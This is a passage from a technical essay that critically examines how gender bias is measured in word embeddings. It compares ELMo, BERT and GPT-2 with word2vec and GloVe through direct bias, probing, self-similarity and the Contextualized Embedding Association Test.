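The explanation is also less obvious than it sounds, because the formula for direct bias takes the absolute value of each cosine before averaging. Suppose "nurse" has a cosine of 0.1 with the gender direction in one sentence and −0.1 in another. The two values do not cancel out, and the score is 0.1. Variation in a word's cosine between sentences therefore cannot bring the score below the absolute value of the word's average cosine.

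Context could still lower the score by adding content that has nothing to do with gender. In the invented example from the first section, "nurse" had the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a cosine of 0.6 with the gender direction. Let each vector have a third number for the topic of the sentence, which is 1 in a sentence about hospitals and −1 in a sentence about schools:

- The vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, −1), and both have a cosine of 0.42.
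- Their average is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 again.

Here the score falls by almost a third, although the gender part of "nurse" is 0.6 in every sentence. If the same happens in ELMo, its score is lower because its vectors depend on context, as Basta and colleagues thought, but the lower score does not mean that the stereotype is weaker.

A word's contextual vector does not always reflect the gender given in its sentence. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, found that in a Dutch version of BERT, the pronoun in sentences like "She is a plumber" often did not move the profession's vector to the female side.

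### Are the numbers comparable?

Basta and colleagues took every word2vec figure from an earlier paper, so the two embeddings differ in training text and dimensions as well as in their use of context. The comparison would be fairer if both kinds of embedding were trained on the same text. Gonen and Goldberg kept the corpus the same in another part of their study, where they compared a debiased version of GloVe with an ordinary one.

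The same GloVe results show how much static embeddings can differ. The neighbour correlation for professions was 0.820 in ordinary GloVe and 0.747 in word2vec. ELMo's average of 0.89 is about as far above GloVe as GloVe is above word2vec, and ELMo's ten runs ranged from 0.801 to 0.961. So the evidence that ELMo is more biased than static embeddings in this respect is weak, even before considering how the test works.

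Bolukbasi and colleagues counted each occupation once in their average. Basta's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Gender bias in natural language processing*, which describes these experiments in more detail, explains that the average for ELMo is taken over sentences, so a common profession counts many times. In the invented example, the absolute cosines of "nurse", "engineer" and "teacher" were 0.6, 0.28 and 0, and direct bias was 0.29. If a corpus has eight sentences about teachers and one each about nurses and engineers, the average over sentences is only 0.09 with the same vectors.

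The word "citizen" occurs 2,408 times in a collection of European Parliament debates that Basta also used. The direct bias calculation used 19,821 lines, so that one word could make up about an eighth of the score.

ELMo's score of 0.03 covers professions only in sentences without the listed gender words. Excluding a sentence such as "he was my doctor" is reasonable, but word2vec learned its vector for "doctor" from sentences with "he" and "she" as well, and nobody can remove their influence afterwards. Its score of 0.08 therefore covers professions across all their uses. Including the excluded sentences might well raise ELMo's score, though part of the increase would be correct information about the person and not bias.

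The clustering and neighbour tests compare a word2vec vector, which summarises every use of a word in the training text, with an ELMo vector from a single sentence, which also reflects that sentence's topic and grammar. K-means tries to split the vectors into the two most compact groups, and in ELMo these may have more to do with topic or grammar than with gender. A match of 70.1% shows that gender is not the main division among the ELMo vectors, but gender could still be easy to predict from them.

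The 1,000 words in the clustering test were the most biased words in the Google News word2vec embedding, so it is not surprising that this embedding separates them almost perfectly. Some of ELMo's own most biased words may not be on the list. Basta acknowledges in the thesis that each corpus may have its own set of biased words, but argues that a common list is more reasonable because results from different lists would not be comparable. A common list makes sense for comparing ELMo across corpora, but this one still makes the comparison with word2vec unfair.

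Gonen and Goldberg looked for each profession's neighbours in a vocabulary of 26,189 words, so the neighbours could be any kind of word. Basta and colleagues looked only among other professions. According to the thesis, their test used the 100 most female-leaning and the 100 most male-leaning professions and looked for 100 neighbours of each. This leaves out the professions in the middle, which usually raises a correlation. And with 100 neighbours each, at least half of the other professions count as neighbours.

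### The follow-up study

Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas extended their tests a year later. Basta (2020), in *Extensive study on the underlying gender bias in contextualized word embeddings*, covers several kinds of English text, different layers of ELMo, and Spanish. The thesis gives results from the same line of work for four English collections. These are the figures for ELMo's top layer:

| Text | Direct bias | Clusters that match gender lean | Correlation with neighbours' gender | Professions found |
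|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 0.031 | 67.9% | 0.160 | 144 |
| News | 0.028 | 66.4% | 0.971 | 114 |
| Medical texts | 0.021 | 79.4% | 1 | 68 |
| European Parliament | 0.050 | 68.4% | 0.919 | 142 |

Direct bias stayed below word2vec's 0.08 in all four collections, so the low score of 2019 was not specific to one corpus. But with the same model, it was more than twice as high in the parliamentary debates as in the medical texts. This difference of 0.029 is more than half of the original gap of 0.05 between ELMo and word2vec.

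The choice of layer mattered much less. When Basta also ran the tests on all three layers joined together, direct bias changed by no more than 0.002 and the clustering results by about two points at most. Basta concluded that gender bias gives no reason to prefer one layer of ELMo over another.

The choice of sentences strongly affected some results. In the medical texts, which contained only 409 of the 1,000 words for the clustering test, results across the ten runs varied by up to 22 percentage points. The average of 79.4% is therefore not good evidence that ELMo's vectors are more biased in medical writing.

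The neighbour test had a serious flaw. The medical texts contained only 68 of the 200 professions, so each profession had 67 possible neighbours, but the test was meant to use 100. Every profession therefore counted as a neighbour of every other, and the correlation of 1 cannot reflect anything about ELMo's vectors. In the news collection, each profession had 113 possible neighbours, so the result depended only on which 13 were left out. Across the four collections, the correlation rose as the number of professions fell.

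Basta recommends discarding the neighbour test when a corpus contains few professions. The 2019 paper does not state how many professions or neighbours it used. If the set-up was the same, having too few professions may also have contributed to the correlation of 0.89, and the correlation is weak evidence that ELMo amplifies bias.

In 2019, Basta and colleagues wanted more emphasis on the neighbour test and the classifier. The thesis instead calls the gender direction and direct bias the most reliable measures across the four collections, though it notes that direct bias distinguishes less well between them. Its abstract also summarises the findings differently, describing gender bias as "encoded strongly" in contextual embeddings without saying that they are less biased than static ones.

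### Spanish

Spanish makes both the swapping and the scoring harder. Articles and adjectives must agree with the noun, so changing one gendered word can make the rest of the sentence ungrammatical. Basta swapped the articles and gendered pairs automatically, corrected the remaining words by hand and checked all 5,848 swapped lines. Every Spanish noun also has a grammatical gender, including the words for objects, so Basta tried to find a separate direction for grammatical gender and removed it from the gender direction.

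The Spanish version of ELMo had a direct bias of 0.12 for the feminine forms of professions and 0.06 for the masculine forms. Basta interprets this as stronger bias in the feminine forms. But "enfermera" means a female nurse by definition, so its closeness to the female end of the direction is not a stereotype, just as it isn't for "queen" in English. Removing the grammatical direction may not have helped much, because it classified nouns as masculine or feminine with an accuracy of only 45–65%, where guessing would give about 50%. The higher scores in Spanish than in English therefore do not show that the Spanish model has stronger stereotypes.

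## Do contextual embeddings learn bias more slowly?

In their 2019 study of ELMo, Basta and colleagues wrote that "it learns in less rate than the normal embeddings", where "it" is either bias or ELMo. The sentence seems to mean that contextual embeddings learn bias more slowly than static ones, but it summarizes a classifier test that measured accuracy, not speed.

Gonen and Goldberg designed the test for static embeddings. They took the 2,500 words that lean most strongly towards "he" in the Google News embedding and the 2,500 that lean most strongly towards "she". They trained a support vector machine on the vectors of 1,000 of these words to predict which way a word leans, then tested it on the other 4,000. Basta and colleagues did the same with ELMo, again using one random sentence per word and ten runs.

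| Embedding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 98.25% |
| Debiased word2vec | 88.88% |
| ELMo | 85.56% (83.33–88.43%) |

The preprint by Basta and colleagues swaps the first two labels, giving 88.88% for the biased vectors and 98.25% for the debiased ones. Gonen and Goldberg's paper has them the other way round, as in the table. The swapped labels make it look as if debiasing made gender easier to predict.

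With the labels corrected, the probe's accuracy on ELMo is about 13 percentage points lower than on ordinary word2vec and 3 points lower than on the debiased version. The probe made about eight times as many errors on ELMo as on ordinary word2vec, though Basta and colleagues call ELMo's accuracy "only slightly lower" than that of both word2vec versions.

### What the accuracy measures

"Rate" here almost certainly means a percentage, since Basta and colleagues describe the 85.56% in the previous sentence as bias learned "with high rate". ELMo had finished training before the experiment began, and its vectors did not improve during the test. Only the support vector machine learned anything, and it had the same number of examples for each embedding. The wording in Basta's thesis, "the classifier learns bias from gendered biased words", is more accurate.

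The result was consistent in the thesis. With ELMo's top layer, average accuracy was between 83.0% and 87.1% on the four English collections, and the ten runs on each collection differed by at most three points. But each collection contained only 2,223 to 3,923 of the 5,000 words, which left fewer than 3,000 for testing the probe.

Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less bias either, because the labels, like those in the clustering test, came from each word's position between "he" and "she" in word2vec. A rule that predicts every label perfectly therefore exists for the original word2vec vectors, but a probe trained on ELMo has to predict labels from a different embedding. For example, "rookie" is one of the most male-leaning words in word2vec. If it leaned female in ELMo, a probe that correctly detected this would be marked wrong.

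Debiased static embeddings also differ a lot from one another. Gonen and Goldberg tested a version of GloVe whose training pushes gender into a single number of each vector, which users can then delete. The probe reached 96.53% on it, compared with 98.65% on ordinary GloVe. The gap between debiased GloVe and debiased word2vec is more than twice the gap between debiased word2vec and ELMo.

### How many examples a probe needs

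A probe can reach the same accuracy on two embeddings but need far more training examples for one of them. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, shows this difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) turns the curve into a single number.

They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors of a list of words, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first batch without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to shorten the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The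 total is the description length:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1})$$

*K* is the number of possible labels, *S* the number of batches, *t*ᵢ the number of labels sent after batch *i*, and *p*ᵢ the probability a probe trained on those labels assigns to the next batch.

Suppose Alice has 800 words labelled male or female and two invented embeddings, A and B. To keep the sums simple, the probe gives every correct label in a batch the same probability:

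| Labels sent | Probability with A | Bits with A | Probability with B | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.6 | 74 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.8 | 64 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | | 160 | | 268 |

By the last batch, the probe works equally well on both embeddings, so a test at that point would find no difference. But encoding the labels takes 268 bits with B and only 160 with A, because the probe took longer to learn the pattern in B. Without a probe, the labels would take 800 bits, so A compresses them about fivefold and B about threefold.

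Voita and Titov show with ELMo that accuracy can be misleading. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and also to predict tags that they had assigned to words at random. On ELMo's fixed vectors, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones, which wrongly suggests that the vectors contained more information about the random tags. The probe could memorise a random tag for each word, but this took more examples, so the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Accuracy on the real tags was almost the same in ELMo's two upper layers, at 97.5% and 97.3%, but the description length was 96 kilobits in one and 115 in the other.

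*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) applies the method to gender and treats higher compression as a sign that gender is easier to extract. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) compares such scores with bias in a task.

Basta and colleagues trained their probe with only one training set size, 1,000 words, which gives a single point on the learning curve. The probe might have come close to 85% after 100 words, or it might still have been improving at 1,000. Training it on 50, 100, 200 and more words from each embedding would show which is true.

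If the probe needed more examples to find a stereotype in ELMo than in static embeddings, the stereotype in ELMo might not be weaker. The probe has to learn to ignore the topic and grammar in each ELMo vector, and it has more irrelevant patterns to rule out because each vector has 1,024 numbers instead of 300. The result would also show how fast the probe learns, not how fast ELMo learned the stereotype.

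### When gender appears during training

To find out how early a model learns bias, researchers measure copies of it saved during training, called checkpoints. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) did this with an LSTM, the type of network inside ELMo. They trained it on about 90 million words of Wikipedia for 40 epochs, or full passes through the text, and repeated the training with three random starting points.

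An LSTM first looks up a fixed vector for each word, which is a static embedding, and then computes contextual values from it. At each checkpoint, van der Wal and colleagues trained a probe to predict gender from the fixed vectors of 82 gendered pairs such as "son" and "daughter". The probe was about 85% accurate after the first epoch and 93% after the third.

Klein and colleagues ran a similar test on their Dutch version of BERT, which they trained on about 26 million words from 508 books. They used contextual vectors from the last layer for 60 gendered pairs and kept the test words out of the probe's training data. Accuracy started at 50%, passed 68% by the end of the second epoch and levelled off just above 92% after epoch 20. They conclude that BERT encodes gender more gradually than the LSTM.

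The slower rise could come from any of several differences between the two models, so it isn't clear evidence that contextual embeddings learn more slowly. One probe used static vectors and the other contextual ones, but the models also differ in language, text, type of network and training task. The amount of training in an epoch differs too. The LSTM went through about 90 million words per epoch, while BERT's training portion had only about 21 million, processed in overlapping passages. BERT also learns only from the words that are blanked out, whereas the LSTM has to predict every word.

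Both probes used words that are gendered by definition, so they show when a model learns gender rather than when it learns stereotypes. Van der Wal and colleagues measured stereotypes separately, using 54 occupations. In the fixed vectors, the occupations moved apart along the gender direction fastest in the first half of the first epoch, and the movement levelled off only in the last 20 epochs.

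They also measured bias in the LSTM's contextual values. They took 276 sentence templates such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" and compared each sentence with versions about a man and about a woman. An occupation counted as biased if its sentences were closer to one version than the other. This bias rose very rapidly in the first few batches of text, fluctuated strongly, and reached about 0.3 in the second half of the first epoch. It then stayed near that level for the remaining 39 epochs.

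In this model, the contextual measure levelled off much earlier than the static one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if contextual embeddings learned bias more slowly, although the two measures have different scales and the contextual values depend on the fixed vectors. The fixed vectors were also trained as part of the LSTM, so they may not develop the way word2vec's do.

The timing also varied by word. A female bias appeared earlier for "nurse" than for "receptionist", although it ended up strong for both. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that frequency may be the reason, since "nurse" occurs 783 times in the training text and "receptionist" only 66.

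### Larger models and single professions

Later studies also find that bias appears early. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) followed models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, the models began to match pronouns to the right gender and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words. Their accuracy on general tasks improved mostly after step 1,000.

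Step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through training, but by then each model had processed about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 20 times the text in the LSTM's first epoch. "Early" can mean very different amounts of text, so a comparison of learning speed needs a stated unit. The bias results also varied widely between runs, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable benchmarks.

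Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained a small model similar to BERT on about 100 million words. They measured bias by how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that went against the stereotype. Bias rose early and then stabilised, while performance on grammar and general knowledge improved more gradually. However, they later refer to the "steady growth" of bias in the same run, so it is unclear how much the bias levelled off.

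Individual words can change a lot while the average stays stable. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) had BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions. They divided the probability of "he" by that of "she" and tracked this ratio through the second half of training, when the models' overall prediction error was no longer falling much.

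In RoBERTa, the standard deviation of the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" was between 21% and 95% of its average, depending on the profession. With an average ratio of 2, the ratio would typically be off by about 0.4 for the steadiest profession and 1.9 for the least steady. Five BERT runs that differed only in their random starting point also differed in which professions were most biased, with correlations of around 0.60. For many professions, the model therefore has no single point at which it has finished learning the bias, and one run of each kind of embedding would not be enough to compare how quickly they learn it.

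Chat models are trained further after they learn to predict text, and their bias can change again during this training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tests the open model Olmo-3-7B at four stages. The measured proportion of bias was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers and 51.5% at the last stage. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, since the pretrained version needed a different format.

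In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia (2026) had OLMo 3 models write stories about people with given occupations. When the prompt stated the person's gender, the later training made stories about men more varied but had a smaller effect, or no significant effect, on stories about women. Both studies examine a model's answers rather than its vectors, so they provide little evidence about when an embedding picks up a stereotype.

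### A test on the same text

None of these checkpoint studies trains a separate static embedding and a contextual one on the same text. A direct test would train both this way and save them after the same number of training words. It would take gender labels from an outside source, such as the share of women in each occupation, so that neither embedding had an advantage. It would also need several runs of each, given how much BERT's results changed with the random starting point.

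Without such a test, "in less rate" can only mean that a probe trained on 1,000 words predicted word2vec's gender labels less accurately from ELMo's vectors than from word2vec's own. The experiment is not evidence that ELMo learned its stereotypes later or needed more text to learn them.

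## How much does a word's measured bias change from sentence to sentence?

Basta and colleagues thought that ELMo's direct bias was low because ELMo gives a profession a different vector in each sentence. This variation could lower direct bias in two ways. The gender component of "nurse" might be strong in some sentences and absent in others, or it might stay the same while the rest of the vector changes, which would also lower the cosine with the gender direction.

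The two main studies of context dependence measured how much whole vectors and association scores change. Neither measured how much a single profession word's position along the gender direction changes, so the evidence for both possibilities is indirect.

### Self-similarity

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured dependence on context by self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. If a word *w* has the vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ in *n* sentences, then

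$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

In an article for the Stanford AI Lab, Ethayarajh uses the example of "dog" in "A panda dog runs" and "A dog is trying to get bacon off its back". Word2vec gives "dog" the same vector in both sentences, so the word's self-similarity, which measures how alike its vectors are across sentences, is 1. Lower values mean that the vector depends more on the sentence.

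A word's raw self-similarity, the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences, can mislead when all words' vectors point in similar directions. A self-similarity of 0.95 means little context dependence if two random words have a cosine near 0, but a great deal if their cosine is 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine between random words in the same layer.

The sentences came from research competitions on sentence similarity, and each word had to appear in at least five different contexts. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, adjusted self-similarity was lower in the upper layers. It was 1 in ELMo's input layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer, where two occurrences of a word were hardly more alike than two random words. Of the three models, GPT-2 produced vectors that depended most on context.

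Words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the least similar to themselves across sentences, although they do not have many distinct meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts matters more than its number of meanings. "Nurse" could therefore have quite different vectors in different sentences even if it always refers to the same occupation. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) supports this conclusion. It compares words across pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and a word's similarity to itself still falls in BERT's higher layers. A change in a word's vector therefore does not necessarily mean that its meaning or gender association has changed.

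GPT-2's ranking as the most context-specific model may also depend on only a few dimensions of its vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) repeated the measurement on Wikipedia text with GPT-2, BERT and two other transformers. When they deleted the five of 768 dimensions that contributed most to the cosines in each layer, self-similarity became consistently high in every layer of every model, including GPT-2. They did not test ELMo.

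### The 5% figure

Ethayarajh also measured how well one fixed vector could represent all of a word's contextual vectors. Maximum explainable variance is the largest share of the vectors' total squared length that a single direction can account for. After Ethayarajh adjusted for random words, the average was under 5% in every layer of all three models. Ethayarajh concluded that a static embedding would be a poor replacement for a contextual one. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) cites the figure as the share of variance in BERT's vectors that static embeddings can explain.

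The figure is hard to reconcile with the definition. In ELMo's input layer, a word's vectors are all identical, so one direction must account for 100% of them. Yet Ethayarajh reports an average below 5% for all layers of ELMo and BERT, even before the adjustment.

Later measurements of BERT also give much higher shares. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, split the average squared length of a word's vectors into two parts:

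$$Q = M + V$$

*M* is the squared length of the word's average vector, and *V* is the average squared distance of its vectors from that average. Both were computed from about 739,000 sentences from books. For the 34 words and word pieces reported from BERT's sixth layer, *M* makes up between 49% ("once") and 83% ("winked") of *M* + *V*. The average vector is a fixed vector, so the best fixed vector must account for at least as much.

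A possible explanation is that Ethayarajh subtracted each word's average vector before looking for the main direction, as is normal in principal component analysis. The 5% would then describe only how a word's vector differs between sentences, and would mean that these differences are spread over many directions. It would not measure the size of the part that stays the same.

### How context can dilute a score

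The split into a stable part and a context part also shows how a score can fall without any change in the gender association. Let *s* be a word's average vector and *c* the part that the sentence adds, so that the word's vector in that sentence is *v* = *s* + *c*. Suppose that *c* is at right angles to both the gender direction *g* and the stable part *s*. Because *c* has no overlap with *g*, the gender component is the same in every sentence:

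$$v \cdot g = s \cdot g$$

But the vector is longer. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is |*s*|² + |*c*|². If *k* is the ratio |*c*|² / |*s*|², then

$$\cos(v, g) = \frac{s \cdot g}{\sqrt{\|s\|^2 + \|c\|^2}} = \frac{\cos(s, g)}{\sqrt{1 + k}}$$

In the invented example from the discussion of Basta and colleagues' results, the stable part and the context part of "nurse" both have length 1, so *k* is 1. The formula gives the same fall in the cosine as before, from 0.6 to 0.42.

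The square root of 1 + *k* must be 0.08 / 0.03, or about 2.67, to turn word2vec's direct bias of 0.08 into ELMo's 0.03. *k* is then about 6.1, so the context part would be about two and a half times as long as the stable part. Self-similarity can be used to check this. If the context parts of different sentences are unrelated, the cosine between two occurrences of a word is 1 / (1 + *k*), before any adjustment for random words.

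| *k* | A score of 0.08 becomes | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.073 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| 6.1 | 0.030 | 0.14 |

The score falls even though the association is unchanged, since each word is exactly as far along the gender direction as before. But gender would now make up a smaller share of each vector, so for a program that ranks words by cosine, the lower score would reflect a real reduction in how much gender matters.

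### Is the context part large enough?

The derivation assumes, among other things, that the stable part of an ELMo vector leans as strongly as the word2vec vector, with an average cosine of 0.08. Nobody has shown this. The assumption that *c* is at right angles to *s* is safer. A word's context parts average to zero by definition, so their overlap with *s* does too.

The assumption that *c* is at right angles to *g* is more doubtful. Basta and colleagues left out sentences with listed gender words, but a word such as "pregnant" can still imply a gender. Ethayarajh found that words in the same sentence become more alike in ELMo's upper layers, so "nurse" might pick up some of its neighbours' gender lean. In BERT, words in the same sentence generally become less alike in the upper layers, and in GPT-2 they are no more alike than random words.

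Even a context part unrelated to gender would overlap with *g* by chance. In 1,024 dimensions, with *k* = 6, this overlap alone would produce an average absolute cosine of about 0.02. Direct bias ignores the cosine's sign, so chance overlap tends to raise the score. A score of 0.03 may be mostly chance overlap.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found ratios far below 6 in BERT. Their ratio *k*, which is *V* divided by *M*, ranges in the sixth layer from 0.2 for "winked" to 1.06 for "once". The only occupation on their list, "hunter", has a *k* of 0.6, which would reduce a score of 0.08 to 0.063. These ratios somewhat understate the context part, because *M* includes a component that all words share in addition to the word's own. ELMo is also a different model, and its ratios could be higher.

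In BERT, frequent words had smaller stable parts and larger context parts. If the same is true of ELMo, dilution would affect Basta and colleagues' score more than a simple average over professions, because they averaged over sentences, which gives frequent professions more weight.

Dilution does not easily explain one result in Basta's thesis. Direct bias hardly changed when Basta joined ELMo's three layers, although one of them is the fixed vector, which has no context part. Suppose the three vectors are equally long, their stable parts lean equally, and *k* is 6 in the two contextual layers. Adding the fixed vector should then raise the score from 0.03 to around 0.05. This argument is rough because the layers may differ in length, but it suggests that dilution is not the whole reason for ELMo's low score.

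A simple, direct test would be to record each profession's position along the gender direction in hundreds of sentences, then compare the variation within professions with the variation between them. If each profession's position hardly varied while the cosines fell, the cause would be dilution. If "nurse" leaned female in some sentences and not in others, the association itself would depend on context.

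### Ten thousand combinations of contexts

Guo and Caliskan measured variation in a bias score more directly, using the association test. With contextual vectors, the effect size depends on which sentence each word's vector comes from. If a test has 20 words and each appears in only two sentences, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible combinations of vectors.

Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws a sample of these combinations. They collected sentences containing the test words from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. For each test they then took the following steps:

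1. Pick one random sentence for every word and compute the word's vector in it.
2. Calculate the effect size from these vectors.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into one weighted average.

For the last step they borrowed a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the statistical method for combining the results of separate studies. It treats each combination as a study whose true effect may differ from the others:

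$$\text{combined effect} = \frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \sigma^2}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the effect size of combination *i*, *V*ᵢ is the variance of the words' associations within it, and σ² is the variance between combinations. The associations are differences between cosines, so *V*ᵢ is typically much smaller than σ². The weights are then almost equal, so the result is close to a plain average.

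Guo and Caliskan ran 14 tests on ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2. Ten came from the original association test, and four concerned African American and Mexican American women. They report that overall bias fell from ELMo to BERT to GPT to GPT-2, while the variance between combinations rose in the same order.

For the association of male names with career and female names with family, the combined effects were as follows. Guo and Caliskan calculated them once with contexts drawn at random and once with the same sentences for every model:

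| Contexts | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Same for every model | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

All four models scored below GloVe's 1.81, but GPT-2 scored higher than GPT here, contrary to the overall ranking. With random contexts, only 4 of the 14 tests put the four models in the reported order. ELMo had the highest score in 13 of the 14 and GPT-2 the lowest in 10. These results therefore support ELMo's place at the top and GPT-2's at the bottom much more strongly than the order of BERT and GPT between them.

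BERT's score on this association fell by more than half when the context sentences changed, although both sets of sentences came from Reddit. An average over 10,000 combinations should hardly change by chance, so the two sets probably differed systematically. Guo and Caliskan nevertheless describe the differences between the two procedures as small.

The large number of combinations also makes nearly every result statistically significant. GPT-2's combined effect for associating mathematics with men and art with women was −0.01, practically zero, yet its p-value was below 0.01. All 10,000 combinations use the same few dozen words, so they cannot show whether the result would hold for other words.

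ELMo's top ranking contradicts Tan and Celis's results with template sentences, where ELMo had the fewest significant gender tests. Guo and Caliskan regard such template results as single draws from the distribution they sample in their test. The two studies also used different ELMo vectors and reported different statistics, so the choice of sentences may not be the only cause of the contradiction.

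### Does more context mean less bias?

Guo and Caliskan attribute their bias ranking to how much each model's vectors depend on context. Bias falls from ELMo to BERT to GPT-2, and Ethayarajh had found that self-similarity, the similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences, falls in the same order. Guo and Caliskan suggest that highly contextual vectors are "almost overfitting to their contexts", which leaves less room for general stereotypes.

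The match is weak evidence because it rests on only three models (Ethayarajh did not measure GPT), and two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. Guo and Caliskan argue that the amount of training text does not explain the pattern. But by their own figures, ELMo was trained on about 9 GB of text, GPT on 13 GB, BERT on 16 GB and GPT-2 on 40 GB, which matches the bias ranking except that BERT and GPT are swapped. The models were also trained on different kinds of text, and Guo and Caliskan did not have the resources to train them on the same collection.

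The study also used the sum of ELMo's layers but only the top layer of the other models. The sum includes a fixed vector for each word, which makes ELMo's scores more stable and closer to those of a static embedding. The top layers of the other models are among their most context-specific. The choice of layers may therefore explain part of the ranking.

ELMo is unusual among contextual embeddings in other ways too. *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (2021) examines which kinds of related words lie close together in ELMo and BERT, and describes ELMo as "not radically different from static embeddings" in this respect. Comparing the layers of a single model would be a fairer test, because the training text and the network would be the same. If Guo and Caliskan are right, bias should fall and its variance should rise as self-similarity falls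 from one layer to the next.

Dilution alone cannot explain their result, because the effect size, unlike direct bias, stays the same when all associations shrink by the same proportion.

Random variation does lower the effect size. Suppose every male name has an association of 0.05 with career and every female name one of −0.05. The gap is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the effect size is 2, the maximum. Now let the sentence add a random amount to each name's association, with an average of zero:

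| Standard deviation of the random amount | Approximate effect size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1.41 |
| 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 |

The average gap between male and female names is 0.10 in every row. The effect size falls only because the standard deviation in the denominator now includes the random variation.

The same variation also makes effect sizes differ more between combinations. If each group has eight names and the random amount is large, the effect sizes would have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they averaged 0.36, as in GPT-2, roughly a quarter of the combinations would show the reverse of the stereotype by chance. ELMo's effect sizes have less room to vary, because their average of 1.27 is closer to the maximum of 2.

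Unrelated content from the sentence would both lower the average measured bias and raise its variance, even if each name's underlying association with career or family never changed. The two results are therefore not separate pieces of evidence for Guo and Caliskan's explanation. GPT-2 also scored only 0.14 on the association of flowers with pleasant words, which suggests that the measurement understates other associations as well as social stereotypes.

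The comparison with self-similarity has a similar weakness, since self-similarity and the bias scores both use cosines. Anything that distorts GPT-2's cosines, such as the few dominant numbers that Timkey and van Schijndel found in its vectors, could lower both.

### One value for many contexts

Bommasani and Liang say that measures which give a contextual model a single bias value, including Guo and Caliskan's test, make a "type error". This is a programming term for using one kind of object where another belongs, such as a word where a calculation needs a number. In their view, a contextual model's bias is closer to a function, which gives a number only after someone supplies a text.

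Word2vec and GloVe associated "librarian" more with women than with men. Bommasani and Liang ran BERT on English Wikipedia and trained a probe to predict, from an occupation word's vector, which gender the passage associated with that word. The probe linked "librarian" mostly to men. Human readers of Wikipedia passages did too, though less strongly.

Bommasani and Liang explain that most librarians mentioned in Wikipedia held senior posts that have mostly gone to men, such as Librarian of Congress. The male lean of "librarian" therefore fits the text BERT was processing, and the word could well lean female in a text about school libraries.

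A static embedding's bias value depends on the text it learned from and is fixed once training ends, whereas a contextual model's value also depends on the text it processes later. For example, Basta's scores for ELMo differed between text collections.

An average can still be meaningful despite this objection. For someone who plans to run one of these models on Reddit comments, the average over such comments is a sensible summary. Guo and Caliskan state which text they used and examine the whole distribution of effect sizes as well as its average. But they are wrong to treat the average as a property of the model alone when they call ELMo the most biased model and GPT-2 the least.

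## Could the score be low because the measure works badly on contextual vectors?

Direct bias and the association test both rely on cosines, which depend partly on properties unrelated to gender, such as the number of dimensions and how tightly the vectors crowd together. Static and contextual embeddings differ in these respects, so their scores could differ even if they had learned the same stereotypes equally well.

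### The score that chance would give

Direct bias is never quite zero in practice, because any two directions overlap a little. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. When *d* is large, these cosines roughly follow a normal distribution, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected score is therefore

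$$E\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

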